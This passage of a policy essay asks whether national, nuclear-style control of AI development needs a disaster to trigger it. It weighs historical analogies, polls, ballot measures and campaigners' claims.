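In a July 2026 essay reported in stol.it's *Britische Ministerin warnt vor desaströsen Folgen durch KI*, the British minister Yvette Cooper argued that the world reached agreement on nuclear weapons only after Hiroshima and could not afford to wait for an AI equivalent. Her chronology is right, but Garton Ash points out that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force only in 1970, 25 years after the bombing. On that timescale, it would be too early to judge international control of AI for decades.

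Garton Ash also doubts that one disaster would be enough to bring about global coordination. Chatham House, a British think tank, argues that such coordination will take a major crisis, and he finds even this too optimistic. He compares AI to ten separate Manhattan Projects run by competing companies, in a world where China and the United States are rivals and a disaster would not hurt everyone equally. These are good reasons to doubt that a shock would bring shared restraint, but weaker reasons to doubt that it would bring national control, because rivalry drove the American and Soviet bomb programmes.

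The type of shock therefore matters as much as its likelihood. Easterly's forecast of damage to infrastructure does not specify whether an accident or a rival's model would cause it. An accident would probably lead to safety rules, as the reactor accidents did, while damage caused by a rival's model would strengthen the case for secrecy and crash funding.

### The case that control can arrive without one

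The wartime bomb programme, the chip controls of 2022 and the order against Anthropic's models all came without a demonstration event, and in each case a few officials could act on their own. A similar group might do so again if a classified assessment alarmed them enough. The public might learn of it only later, so the lack of visible control on 4 December is slightly weaker evidence than it appears. But a crash programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project would be hard to hide, because it would need chips, power and staff that the companies were already competing for.

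Congress might also act because of public pressure that had built up gradually. In one exit poll in November, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. Voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres. Many of these voters may have been thinking about electricity bills. An AP-NORC poll in September is more direct evidence of concern about AI itself, since 64 per cent of Americans said it was developing too fast. No single event explains these figures, though the summer's break-in may have contributed.

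That week Bernie Sanders told the Senate that AI development should be considered a national emergency, a securitizing move that no disaster had prompted. A new group called Irreplaceable launched a campaign to halt frontier AI development, modelled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s. Its director, Phil Aroneanu, told AP that opposition to regulation was becoming untenable and that once it broke, "it's going to break dramatically". The threshold model allows for such a sudden change, caused by accumulated pressure rather than a shock. But Aroneanu is campaigning for that outcome, and he gave no date.

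These campaigners want to halt AI or regulate it more tightly. Many of them would oppose an administration that took over a laboratory to build AI faster. Public pressure could well produce strong regulation in 2027 without a shock, but it is much less likely to lead to nuclear-style control than a few officials' fear of a rival.
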